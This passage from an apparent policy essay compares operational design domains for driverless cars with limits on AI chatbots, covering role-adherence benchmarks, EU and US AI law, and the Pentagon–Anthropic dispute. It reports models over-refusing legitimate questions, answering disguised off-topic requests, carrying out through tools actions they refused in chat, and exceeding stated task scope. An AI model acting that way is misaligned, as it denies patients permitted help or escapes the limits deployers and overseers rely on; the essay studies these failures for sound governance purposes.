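Harm from a chatbot can also happen long after the conversation and in a different place. A patient may read an answer on Monday, skip a tablet on Thursday and have a stroke the following week in another town. She may pass the advice to a neighbour who takes a similar-looking pill. A car that leaves its ODD can usually limit the danger by stopping, but after a chatbot stops talking, people can still act on the advice it has already given. The hospital would need a way to contact patients afterwards, and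 it may never learn that anything went wrong.

### Whether models keep to an assigned role

Even if the hospital has described its boundary well and the model has the facts it needs, the model must still keep to the boundary. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of this task by checking whether a model given one job declines questions that plainly belong to another.

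The researchers wrote 21 system prompts, each of which turned a model into an assistant with a single role, such as scheduling medical appointments or helping bank customers. The prompts listed what the assistant could and couldn't do and gave it a standard message for refusing other requests. In each language (English, Chinese and Hindi), every assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a collection of exam questions. It also received a disguised version of each exam question, which another model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job.

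The score combines the share of legitimate questions that a model accepts, *A*, with the average share of plain and disguised off-topic questions that it refuses, *R*:

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low, so a model can't do well by answering everything or by refusing everything.

The researchers tested 20 open-weight models. In the main comparison, which covered 12 of them, English scores ranged from 23.84% for Llama-3.1 (8B) to 79.96% for Mistral (24B). The Llama model accepted nearly every legitimate question but refused only a quarter of the plain exam questions and fewer than 2% of the disguised ones. Mistral refused most exam questions of both kinds, but also 27% of the legitimate questions. A patient might reasonably prefer a chatbot that occasionally answers off-topic questions to one that refuses so many legitimate ones.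 Scores varied even more among Qwen models running in a reasoning mode, from 3.80% to 88.64%.

Lei and colleagues tried a simple fix, adding a line after the user's message that told the model to forget the text above it, focus on the system prompt and then respond. Llama-3.3 (70B) rose from about 54% to 95%, and Qwen-3 (30B) gained almost 27 percentage points. But Gemma-3 (27B) lost about 13 points because it began to refuse most legitimate questions. A hospital would therefore have to test the fix on its own model before relying on it.

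One lapse also made others more likely, whereas a geofence doesn't get weaker after a car crosses it. When Llama-3.3 played a personnel assistant, it refused 69% of disguised questions at first, but only 3% immediately after it had answered one.

These models are old now, and the leading closed models of the time did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.45% in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.09% and GPT-5 89.04%. The best models of 2025 could mostly keep to a simple role, at least when the forbidden questions came from an exam paper. This test doesn't cover the hospital's hard cases, which are slightly too specific questions about tablets.

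*Compass* (Choi and Lee, 2026) tested seven models on 5,920 requests written for eight industries, each with an organisation's own rules. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13–40% of the forbidden requests designed to get past the rules.

### When several rules apply at once

Even cooperative users cause difficulty, because they don't separate their questions according to the rules that apply to each. A discharged patient might ask in one message when to take the evening tablet, whether to skip it after two glasses of wine, and whether the clinic could move Friday's appointment. The chatbot should answer the first question from the discharge letter, send the second to a nurse, and perhaps check the patient's identity before handling the third.

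*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that 47.6% of 1,000 real requests to deployed chatbots involved more than one of the organisation's rules. Chatbots made mistakes on these about three times as often as on requests that involved a single rule. The researchers then invented 30 companies with a total of 882 rules and wrote 900 requests that each involved several rules.

Five models had error rates between 2.42% and 4.15% when each rule applied alone, and between 15.89% and 49.33% when the same rules applied together. GPT-5.5 did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the wider comparison of nine models, got 27% wrong. Request length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the longest and shortest requests had similar error rates.

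For seven of the nine models, the hardest rules were those that required a check before an answer. The models often gave the answer first. In a hospital, a model could explain how to take a painkiller before asking what else the patient takes.

These rates probably overstate the errors a hospital should expect in daily use. Liu and colleagues chose combinations of rules that were likely to arise together in one request, but had each request written to provoke a particular kind of mistake, such as revealing protected information. When they kept the combinations but removed that pressure, the error rate in a smaller trial was about 11%, compared with 32% for the full method. So if the chatbot passes a test on each rule separately, its testers have only weak evidence that it will handle an ordinary message.

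Conditions combine for cars too, and ISO lets a developer set a lower top speed for rain. Rain and speed are both quantities, so a developer can list a top speed for each level of rain in a table, but nobody can list a limit for every mixture of requests that a worried patient might type.

### Narrowing what the model can reach

If a topic is hard to restrict, the hospital can rely more on limiting users, data and tools. It can require patients to sign in with a code from the ward, let the model read only the signed-in patient's letter, and give the model a view-only appointments account.

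There is good evidence that a model's refusals are no substitute for limits on its tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in conversation with what they do when they have tools. Models would refuse an unsafe request in text but carry it out through a tool. In the worst cases, they carried out up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A hospital that tested only what its chatbot says would therefore overestimate the chatbot's safety.

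Written limits on an agent's actions can also fail. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going outside the scope stated in their instructions. The models stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the more capable ones did not consistently do so more often. The test was a deliberate worst case, since real tasks usually have a permitted solution, but the results are a good reason not to give a model a tool it must never use.

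*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI support agent receives the capabilities that belong to its role. A customer asked for a refund above the role's $500 approval limit. The agent looked up the account, checked what the customer had bought and opened a ticket for someone with more authority. It did not issue the refund. In three of ten trials, however, the agent's final message exposed details of the system's internal workings and treated the role's rules as an attack.

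Restricting tools reduces risk less for the discharge chatbot than for an agent that moves money, because the chatbot mainly gives advice. Even with no tools, it could tell a patient to double a dose. Restricting its data helps more. For example, the hospital could have the software insert the pharmacist's dosing instructions word for word and let the model explain the rest.

### Certifying the product

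The other reply is to define the ODD for the finished product, which has users and a purpose, rather than for the model inside it. This follows the aircraft analogy, and a recent evaluation at the United Nations supports it. In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment*, Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses World Bank documents to answer questions. The system combines Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model, with document search and refusal filters. They concluded that the model's documentation alone was not enough to infer the system's safety.

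Both the model and the system around it affected their results. According to one automatic judge, the model alone complied with 31.9% of a standard set of harmful requests, and the full system with 2.19%. That judge failed on almost half of the system's answers, and a second judge's figure was 12.81%, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it first appears. In an identical set-up, GPT-5 was 49 to 51 percentage points better than Apertus at declining questions that the documents couldn't answer.

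A product's certificate should therefore name the model as well as the use, and it should lapse when the developer replaces the model. This would burden hospitals that rent a hosted model, because the developer decides when to replace it. Certifying a product this way would still take much less work than assessing the model for every use, and an assessor could finish it.

On this view, a general-purpose model has no operational design domain of its own, but a product built on it can have one. This also seems the best reading of Khlaaf's proposal, since she asks for an assessment of each intended use.

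### Putting authority and social rules in the ODD

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, describes how an AI agent might check its operational design domain (ODD) while it runs. This ODD has five dimensions. Three resemble those of a car's ODD: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as time and occupancy. The other two are governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy and restricted roles.

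Their example is a care robot that uses a language model to plan its work. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed and disturb nobody who is resting. The plan passes through three layers of checks:

1. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions, the rules and the caregiver's authority before the robot looks at the building. It would reject a plan that entered a room during rest hours.
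2. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot may not go there. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so it must go slowly.
3. The functional layer controls the movement itself. If a resident steps into the corridor, the robot waits.

Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes, which is why engineers call this an assume-guarantee design. The guarantees are probabilities. If *p*<sub>U</sub> is the chance that the user layer does its job, the chance that the whole system is safe is

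*p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|O,U</sub>

where the second term is the operational layer's success rate when the user layer has succeeded, and the third is the functional layer's when both have. With 98% at each step, the result is about 94%. A weak layer lowers the total however good the others are.

The operational layer can also change the agent's level of autonomy inside its ODD, the tools it may use and how long it may work before someone checks on it. A hospital could similarly let its chatbot book appointments during the day but only take messages at night.

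Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for language models. Each step of an agent's work depends on the earlier ones, which violates the assumptions of standard statistical methods. A new model would need new estimates, and if several layers use the same model, they may fail together. The claim that all three layers are "structurally required" also fits a robot better than a chatbot, which has no arm or wheels for the functional layer to control.

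Their inclusion of authority and social rules is the more useful idea for a hospital, because it turns "a nurse must be available" into a condition of operation, like daylight for a car. The operational layer still needs a source for each reading. For the discharge chatbot, the sources might be these:

| Condition | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to an adult recently discharged from this ward | A sign-in code linked to the patient's record |
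| The patient has none of the excluded diagnoses | The record, if the hospital connects it and keeps it up to date |
| The conversation is in English or Portuguese | The text itself |
| A nurse is free to take over | A nurse who has signed in for the shift; the rota is a poorer guide |
| The discharge letter covers the question | The model's judgment, which may be wrong |
| The person typing is the patient and understands the answer | Nothing reliable, though asking the patient to repeat the instruction would help |

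Software can check the account, the diagnoses and the nurse's presence before the model responds, much as a car checks its position before it starts driving itself. It can't check in advance what a question means or who is holding the phone. The hospital should choose which patients and medicines to include assuming the chatbot will sometimes misread the question or mistake who is asking. That probably means excluding anyone on a drug for which one misunderstood dose could be fatal.

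## Governments as rule-makers and customers for general-purpose models

Governments can require limits that organizations might otherwise set by choice, as a hospital usually does when it restricts its chatbot to certain patients and medicines. They mostly do this by banning specific uses, such as hiring or therapy, or attaching conditions to them. They also buy general-purpose models, so they can influence permitted uses through the contracts they sign or refuse.

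### Intended purpose in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The Act's central term is "intended purpose", defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The provider, usually the developer, specifies this purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

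This definition covers conditions as well as tasks, so it can include everything in an operational design domain (ODD). CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains that the definition comes from product safety law, however, and it fits awkwardly with a product that has no specific use. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can give its purpose as answering questions, which excludes almost nothing.

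Article 5 of the Act bans some practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and exploiting people's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Some bans apply only in certain settings. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use similar software on its customers if it meets other conditions.

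The Act allows high-risk uses under certain conditions. Annex III lists these uses under eight headings, including education, employment, essential services and policing. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, much as a carmaker certifies its own brakes, whereas a robotaxi in California needs the state's approval.

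AI in a regulated product can also be high-risk. The hospital's discharge chatbot would probably not count as high-risk if it were meant to reword a leaflet that a clinician had approved. If it were meant to advise patients on their doses, it could count as a medical device and, depending on its class, as high-risk AI.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council then agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

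### A customer who ignores the terms

CEE Legal Matters gives the example of a company whose employee uses Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, to screen job applications after Microsoft has forbidden this in its terms. Suppose the employee is a recruiter at a furniture company who pastes in 300 CVs and asks for the best 20. Once the high-risk rules apply, the case would go roughly like this:

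1. Filtering job applications is a high-risk use under Annex III.
2. Microsoft has excluded that use, so it can argue that it never provided a high-risk system.
3. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The furniture company may therefore have become a provider.
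4. Microsoft is no longer the provider of that particular system. An original provider must normally give the new one information and technical access, but Article 25 lifts this duty if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk.

The furniture company would then have to account for the training of a model whose internals it has never seen, and Article 25 would give it no right to demand that information from Microsoft. In practice, it would have to stop or find a supplier that permits use in hiring. The rule is a good deterrent, but it does little to make CV screening safer for a company that wants to do it properly.

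The fine for breaking a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. (For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure is the limit.)

It is unclear whether one recruiter's misuse would make the whole company a provider. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told the news service MLex, whose article CEE Legal Matters carried, that the provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies may not know what their staff are doing. Managers might find out only when a rejected applicant asks for the data the company holds on them.

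Developers also face uncertainty about when a use counts as a purpose of their system. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thinks they could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. Regulators might reply that a developer that permits hiring in its usage policy has accepted hiring as a purpose. Some developers have avoided the argument by excluding all high-risk uses in their terms.

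This creates a bad incentive. A developer that tests its model on CVs and openly permits its use in hiring takes on far more work than one that forbids that use on paper and never checks whether customers comply. The model may be identical in both cases, with no technical barrier to stop a recruiter from using it. The definition of intended purpose offers some protection, because a developer can't easily exclude hiring in its terms while promoting it in its sales material. It would also help if an exclusion counted only when the developer took reasonable steps to enforce it, such as acting on evidence that a customer was screening applicants.

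The delay covers Article 25, among other provisions. Until December 2027, the recruiter's actions may break Microsoft's terms, and perhaps discrimination or data protection law, but they will not make the furniture company a provider.

### American rules for one setting at a time

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so states and a few cities have regulated AI in particular settings. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes. If a session is recorded or transcribed, they need the client's written consent to use AI for those other tasks. The AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions, and the therapist must review any treatment plan it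 drafts. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The Illinois law exempts self-help material that does not purport to be therapy. A general chatbot that discusses someone's low mood may therefore be lawful, while a product that offers the same conversation as "AI therapy" is not. So the developer's description of its product matters in Illinois too, even though the law doesn't use the European term.

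New York and California allow companion chatbots but impose conditions on them. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of" meeting a user's social needs across repeated conversations. Many general-purpose chatbots can do that, whatever their developers intended, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. SAE and ISO differ similarly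 over whether an ODD describes a car's design or its capability.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days beforehand. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

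impact ratio = selection rate for the group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply, though it may face a discrimination claim under another law. The furniture company's recruiter would have to consider this rule in New York well before facing Europe's high-risk duties.

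The table compares these rules with conditions that an authority might put on a driverless car.

| Rule | What it does to the setting | Rough equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Closes it to AI acting alone; allows support under a licensed professional | A type of road where the car needs a trained person at the wheel |
| New York and California, companion chatbots | Leaves it open, with disclosures, reminders and a plan for emergencies | A limit on duration, together with a plan for reaching a safe state |
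| New York City, hiring | Leaves it open if the tool has a recent audit | A road that the car may use after recent testing, with no pass mark |

The Illinois law is the closest parallel to California's order barring Waymo from freeways, but it is much less flexible. California restricted one company after a series of incidents and must lift the restriction once satisfied with the company's data. Illinois barred every model from providing therapy at once, and a developer with excellent trial results would have to persuade the legislature to change the law, because no official can review the results and lift the ban.

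That rigidity is easier to defend if the law is partly about who ought to give therapy, which no clinical trial can settle. If its only purpose is to protect people from unsafe treatment, it should include a way to allow products that are shown to be safe, especially where human therapists are scarce or expensive.

### The fight over state laws

Developers and the Trump administration object that separate state rules create a patchwork. San Diego faced the same objection when it asked for a say over robotaxis. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

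President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

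As Butler says, an executive order can't repeal a statute, but the threat of a lawsuit can still affect what a state does. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Legislators may have had reasons besides the lawsuits for changing the law.

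By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

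The more serious attempt is in Congress. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, states would have kept laws of general application, common-law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI.

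In return, large developers would have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

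The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Its ban on state rules has no three-year limit in the sponsors' summary, but it covers only new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) identifies frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets. States would keep their rules for deployers and users, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchasing.

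LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee. Since then, Democrats have won the House, and the new members take their seats in January. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline based on "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. That would answer Carson's objection, but somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective, which would be hard for a state law that required fewer reports but stricter audits. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must also survive a possible presidential veto.

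### Whether rules on development and use can be kept apart

The June draft and the July bill both depend on a division in which the federal government would regulate how companies build models and the states would regulate what people do with them. This is similar to the division between a vehicle's equipment and the roads it may use.

Some laws are easy to classify as rules about either a model's development or its use. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and Trahan's office listed it among the laws that the June draft would displace. Illinois's limits on AI therapy are about use, so a hospital could comply by changing what its chatbot is for, without changing the model.

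Laws on companion chatbots are harder to classify as rules on use or rules on development. Suppose California requires a companion chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal user. An operator that rents a model can add a filter or rewrite its instructions, but if these fail in long conversations, the reliable remedy may be to train the model differently. When the operator is also the developer, the rule on use affects development. The developer may prefer to train one model for the whole country, so California's requirements could change the model people use in Ohio.

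The sponsors themselves had trouble drawing the line. Trahan's office said the June draft would displace only part of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content. A watermark is part of how a company builds its product, but its purpose is to inform people who see the output later.

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could limit the order to "particular purposes or uses", to certain people or to certain means of access, or make it depend on circumstances such as whether specified safeguards were in place.

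This is the nearest thing in these proposals to an ODD restriction for a model. The Secretary could, for example, leave a model available for most work but close it to laboratory biology except for approved users. The procedure resembles the one California used against Waymo, with some important differences:

| | California's order for a driverless car | Proposed federal order for a model |
|---|---|---|
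| Ground for acting at once | An imminent hazard | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long it lasts | Until the company satisfies the Department | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding |
| Hearing | Company asks within 5 days; hearing within 21 days of the request | Company asks within 10 days; decision within 30 days of the request |

The federal order would expire unless the Secretary found new grounds for it, which protects developers from a restriction that is no longer justified. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also very high. It requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers such as weapons or loss of control. A chatbot that gave bad medication advice to one patient at a time would never meet that threshold, however many patients it harmed.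 The bill leaves that problem to the states, other federal laws and the hospital.

The July bill draws a more workable line between development and use than the June draft, though no such line can be clean. A court can decide whether a state has demanded an audit for catastrophic risk more easily than it can decide whether a rule "specifically" regulates development. The harder cases will be laws that require an outcome in one setting but that developers can meet only by retraining the model. It seems better to let states keep those laws and accept some effect on development, because otherwise a developer could defeat almost any rule on use by showing that compliance would require changing its model.

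### When the customer is the defence department

A government that wants to buy a model has to accept the developer's limits, negotiate them away or choose another supplier. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic failed to agree on limits, and the department did more than switch suppliers.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The two positions were incompatible, and the dispute then moved quickly, according to the account of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

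- 24 February: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses.
- 26 February: Anthropic refused.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk.
- 6 March: the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful in August, holding that the department had punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI.

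The other designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

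On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility, and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, both the California and Washington rulings stand, and the department may keep Claude out of its systems.

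### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

The case for the department begins with democracy. Voters chose the president, Congress can forbid a military practice, and courts can hear complaints about it, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the rules for soldiers would depend partly on which company had won a contract, much as the hospital's permitted uses depended on its choice of developer.

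Another, practical argument is that a developer may be able to change a hosted model overnight, whereas a company can't alter a rifle after delivering it. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes Hegseth's central point to be that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Any buyer could reasonably share that worry, and the hospital faces a milder version of it whenever its developer replaces a model.

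On the other side, a use can be lawful even if the model can't do it safely, as may be the case for a weapon that fires without human approval. The developer is likely to know things about the model's failures that the customer doesn't, and a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people should be free not to sell it for that purpose. The law may also be out of date. Legislators who wrote rules for surveillance by human analysts did not have to consider a system that could read and connect millions of records in an afternoon.

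Anthropic can defend its prohibition on autonomous weapons with its technical knowledge, but it mostly can't defend its prohibition on surveillance that way. A model may be able to monitor people well, and the objection is that nobody should do so, which is a question on which Anthropic has no special expertise. It can still decline to take part, as a printer may decline to print something legal, but its refusal deserves less weight as evidence about safety.

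The democratic argument justifies the department in buying from another company. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the military, since limits on a contractor's tool could also delay a military operation. But it does not support punishing a company for defending its terms in public, so the August ruling matters even if the September ruling stands.

A narrower remedy for part of the department's fear is a contract that locks the model version, requires notice of any change and forbids the developer to alter the model remotely during an operation. This would not remove refusals already trained into the model, but the department could find those by testing it before buying.

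Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by legislating on them, and a developer's private terms would then matter much less. The FRONTIER Act would not settle it, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

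## What local and central actors each know

In the dispute over military use, Anthropic knew more than the defence department about how its model fails, but less about what the department's operations require. Arguments over driverless cars often involve a similar split in knowledge. A local actor, such as a fire service, a city or a hospital, is close to the setting where a system runs. A central actor, such as a developer, a state or a national agency, sees or governs many of those settings. The terms are relative, so California is a central actor compared with San Francisco but a local one compared with the federal government.

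### Four kinds of knowledge

Choosing the right boundary requires knowing how the system fails, what the deployment setting is like, how often rare harms occur, and which risks the people affected accept. No single party is well placed to know all of this.

| What someone has to know | Who knows it for driverless cars | Who knows it for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| How the system fails | Mostly the developer, which has the software, the logs and the simulations | Mostly the developer, though it may not see how a deployer has set the model up |
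| What the place or setting is like | Fire crews, traffic engineers, bus drivers, residents | The deployer's staff and the people they serve |
| How often rare harms occur | Whoever can pool the miles of a large fleet, usually the developer | Often nobody: the developer sees many conversations but few outcomes, and a hospital sees outcomes for only its own patients |
| Which risks people accept | Riders, other road users and neighbours | Patients and their relatives |

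The developer's advantage is clearest in knowing why the system fails. A fire captain can see that a robotaxi has stopped across a driveway, but can't tell whether its software misidentified the hoses or it is waiting for a remote worker's response. Only the developer can tell which happened, and the two faults need different repairs.

Acceptable risk is the hardest item to assign. A rider's trip also puts the cyclist in the next lane at risk, and the cyclist gets nothing in return. Some San Franciscans want Waymos off the streets during large events. Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco, in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), that this might work for a while, but that a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night. San Diego's council and the city's organised blind residents also disagreed about Waymo, so a local government is only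 a rough guide to what its people would accept.

Some patients would rather have an instant answer that is occasionally wrong, and others would rather wait for a nurse. A hospital can ask its patients which they prefer, but the developer has no practical way to ask the patients of one ward.

### Hayek's argument for the "man on the spot"

The best-known case for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against central planning of an economy, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

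1. If one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a problem "purely one of logic".
2. No mind has them. The facts exist as scattered bits of knowledge, incomplete and often contradictory, in the heads of many people.
3. Some of this knowledge is scientific, and a well-chosen body of experts may hold the best of it. The rest concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.
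4. Circumstances keep changing, so somebody has to keep adjusting the plan.
5. Local knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics. To compile statistics, people lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences.
6. The planner therefore has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".
7. That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere. In a market, prices supply this knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

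Much of this fits operating boundaries well. A street that was safe at noon may be full of fire hoses by one o'clock. But the third step gives a good deal of support to central actors, since experts can collect knowledge of how driving software fails.

The fifth step is weaker than it was in 1945. Waymo's cars can report where each one stopped and when, to the second, and nobody has to average the reports before sending them. The reports still leave out whatever the car didn't detect or couldn't interpret, such as who was waiting for the ambulance behind it.

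When a driverless car blocks a fire engine, it harms the city, but no price conveys that harm to the developer. A fine would be a crude substitute. San Francisco officials noted in 2023 that a human driver who fails to yield to an emergency vehicle pays $490, and California has since let police cite the companies that run driverless cars.

Hayek was also comparing central planners with individuals in a market, not states with cities. A mayor is closer to events than an official in Sacramento, but is still a central planner compared with a battalion chief. His argument therefore supports giving some discretion to the people at the scene, but it gives much less support to a city council that wants to vote on robotaxis in general.

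### What San Francisco's fire crews wrote down

San Francisco has better records than most cities for testing these ideas because its firefighters began writing reports early. In June 2022, a crew saw an empty Cruise car driving hazardously. A Fire Department reviewer commented on the crew's report, "These things are going to hurt someone", and another reviewer asked a colleague to make clear to Cruise how serious this was.

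By August 2023 the department had about 55 reports of driverless cars entering fire and emergency scenes, most of them written since May (Mission Local, 2023). It filed them as "Unusual Occurrence" reports until June, when it renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

That month, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) presented the city's evidence to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city had received almost 600 incident reports since driverless service began. Its officials didn't know the total number of unexpected stops because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose it.

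They also listed occasions when the cars would have to respond promptly to a person directing traffic: special events, traffic signal outages, motorcades and storm damage. They pointed out that an officer in the middle of an intersection can't safely walk away to talk to a remote adviser about one car.

Waymo's cars have since had well-publicised trouble on three of those four occasions: a power cut in December 2025, a holiday crowd in July 2026 and floods in November 2026. Anybody who directs traffic for a living could have written the list, so one shouldn't make too much of this. But the list is a good example of Hayek's point because the knowledge in it was ordinary to the people who had it. They had presented it in public more than two years before the power cut.

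### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars wait until someone answers. This precaution is sensible when one signal fails, but when signals fail across a third of the city, the requests pile up and the cars wait in the road.

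*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, lets readers compare the two sides' accounts of that afternoon.

| Time | What the city's staff encountered | What Waymo reported |
|---|---|---|
| From noon | | Some dark signals, but no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 pm | The first firefighters to reach the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic, and spend time moving it | |
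| About 3 pm | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency line | The company starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late | |
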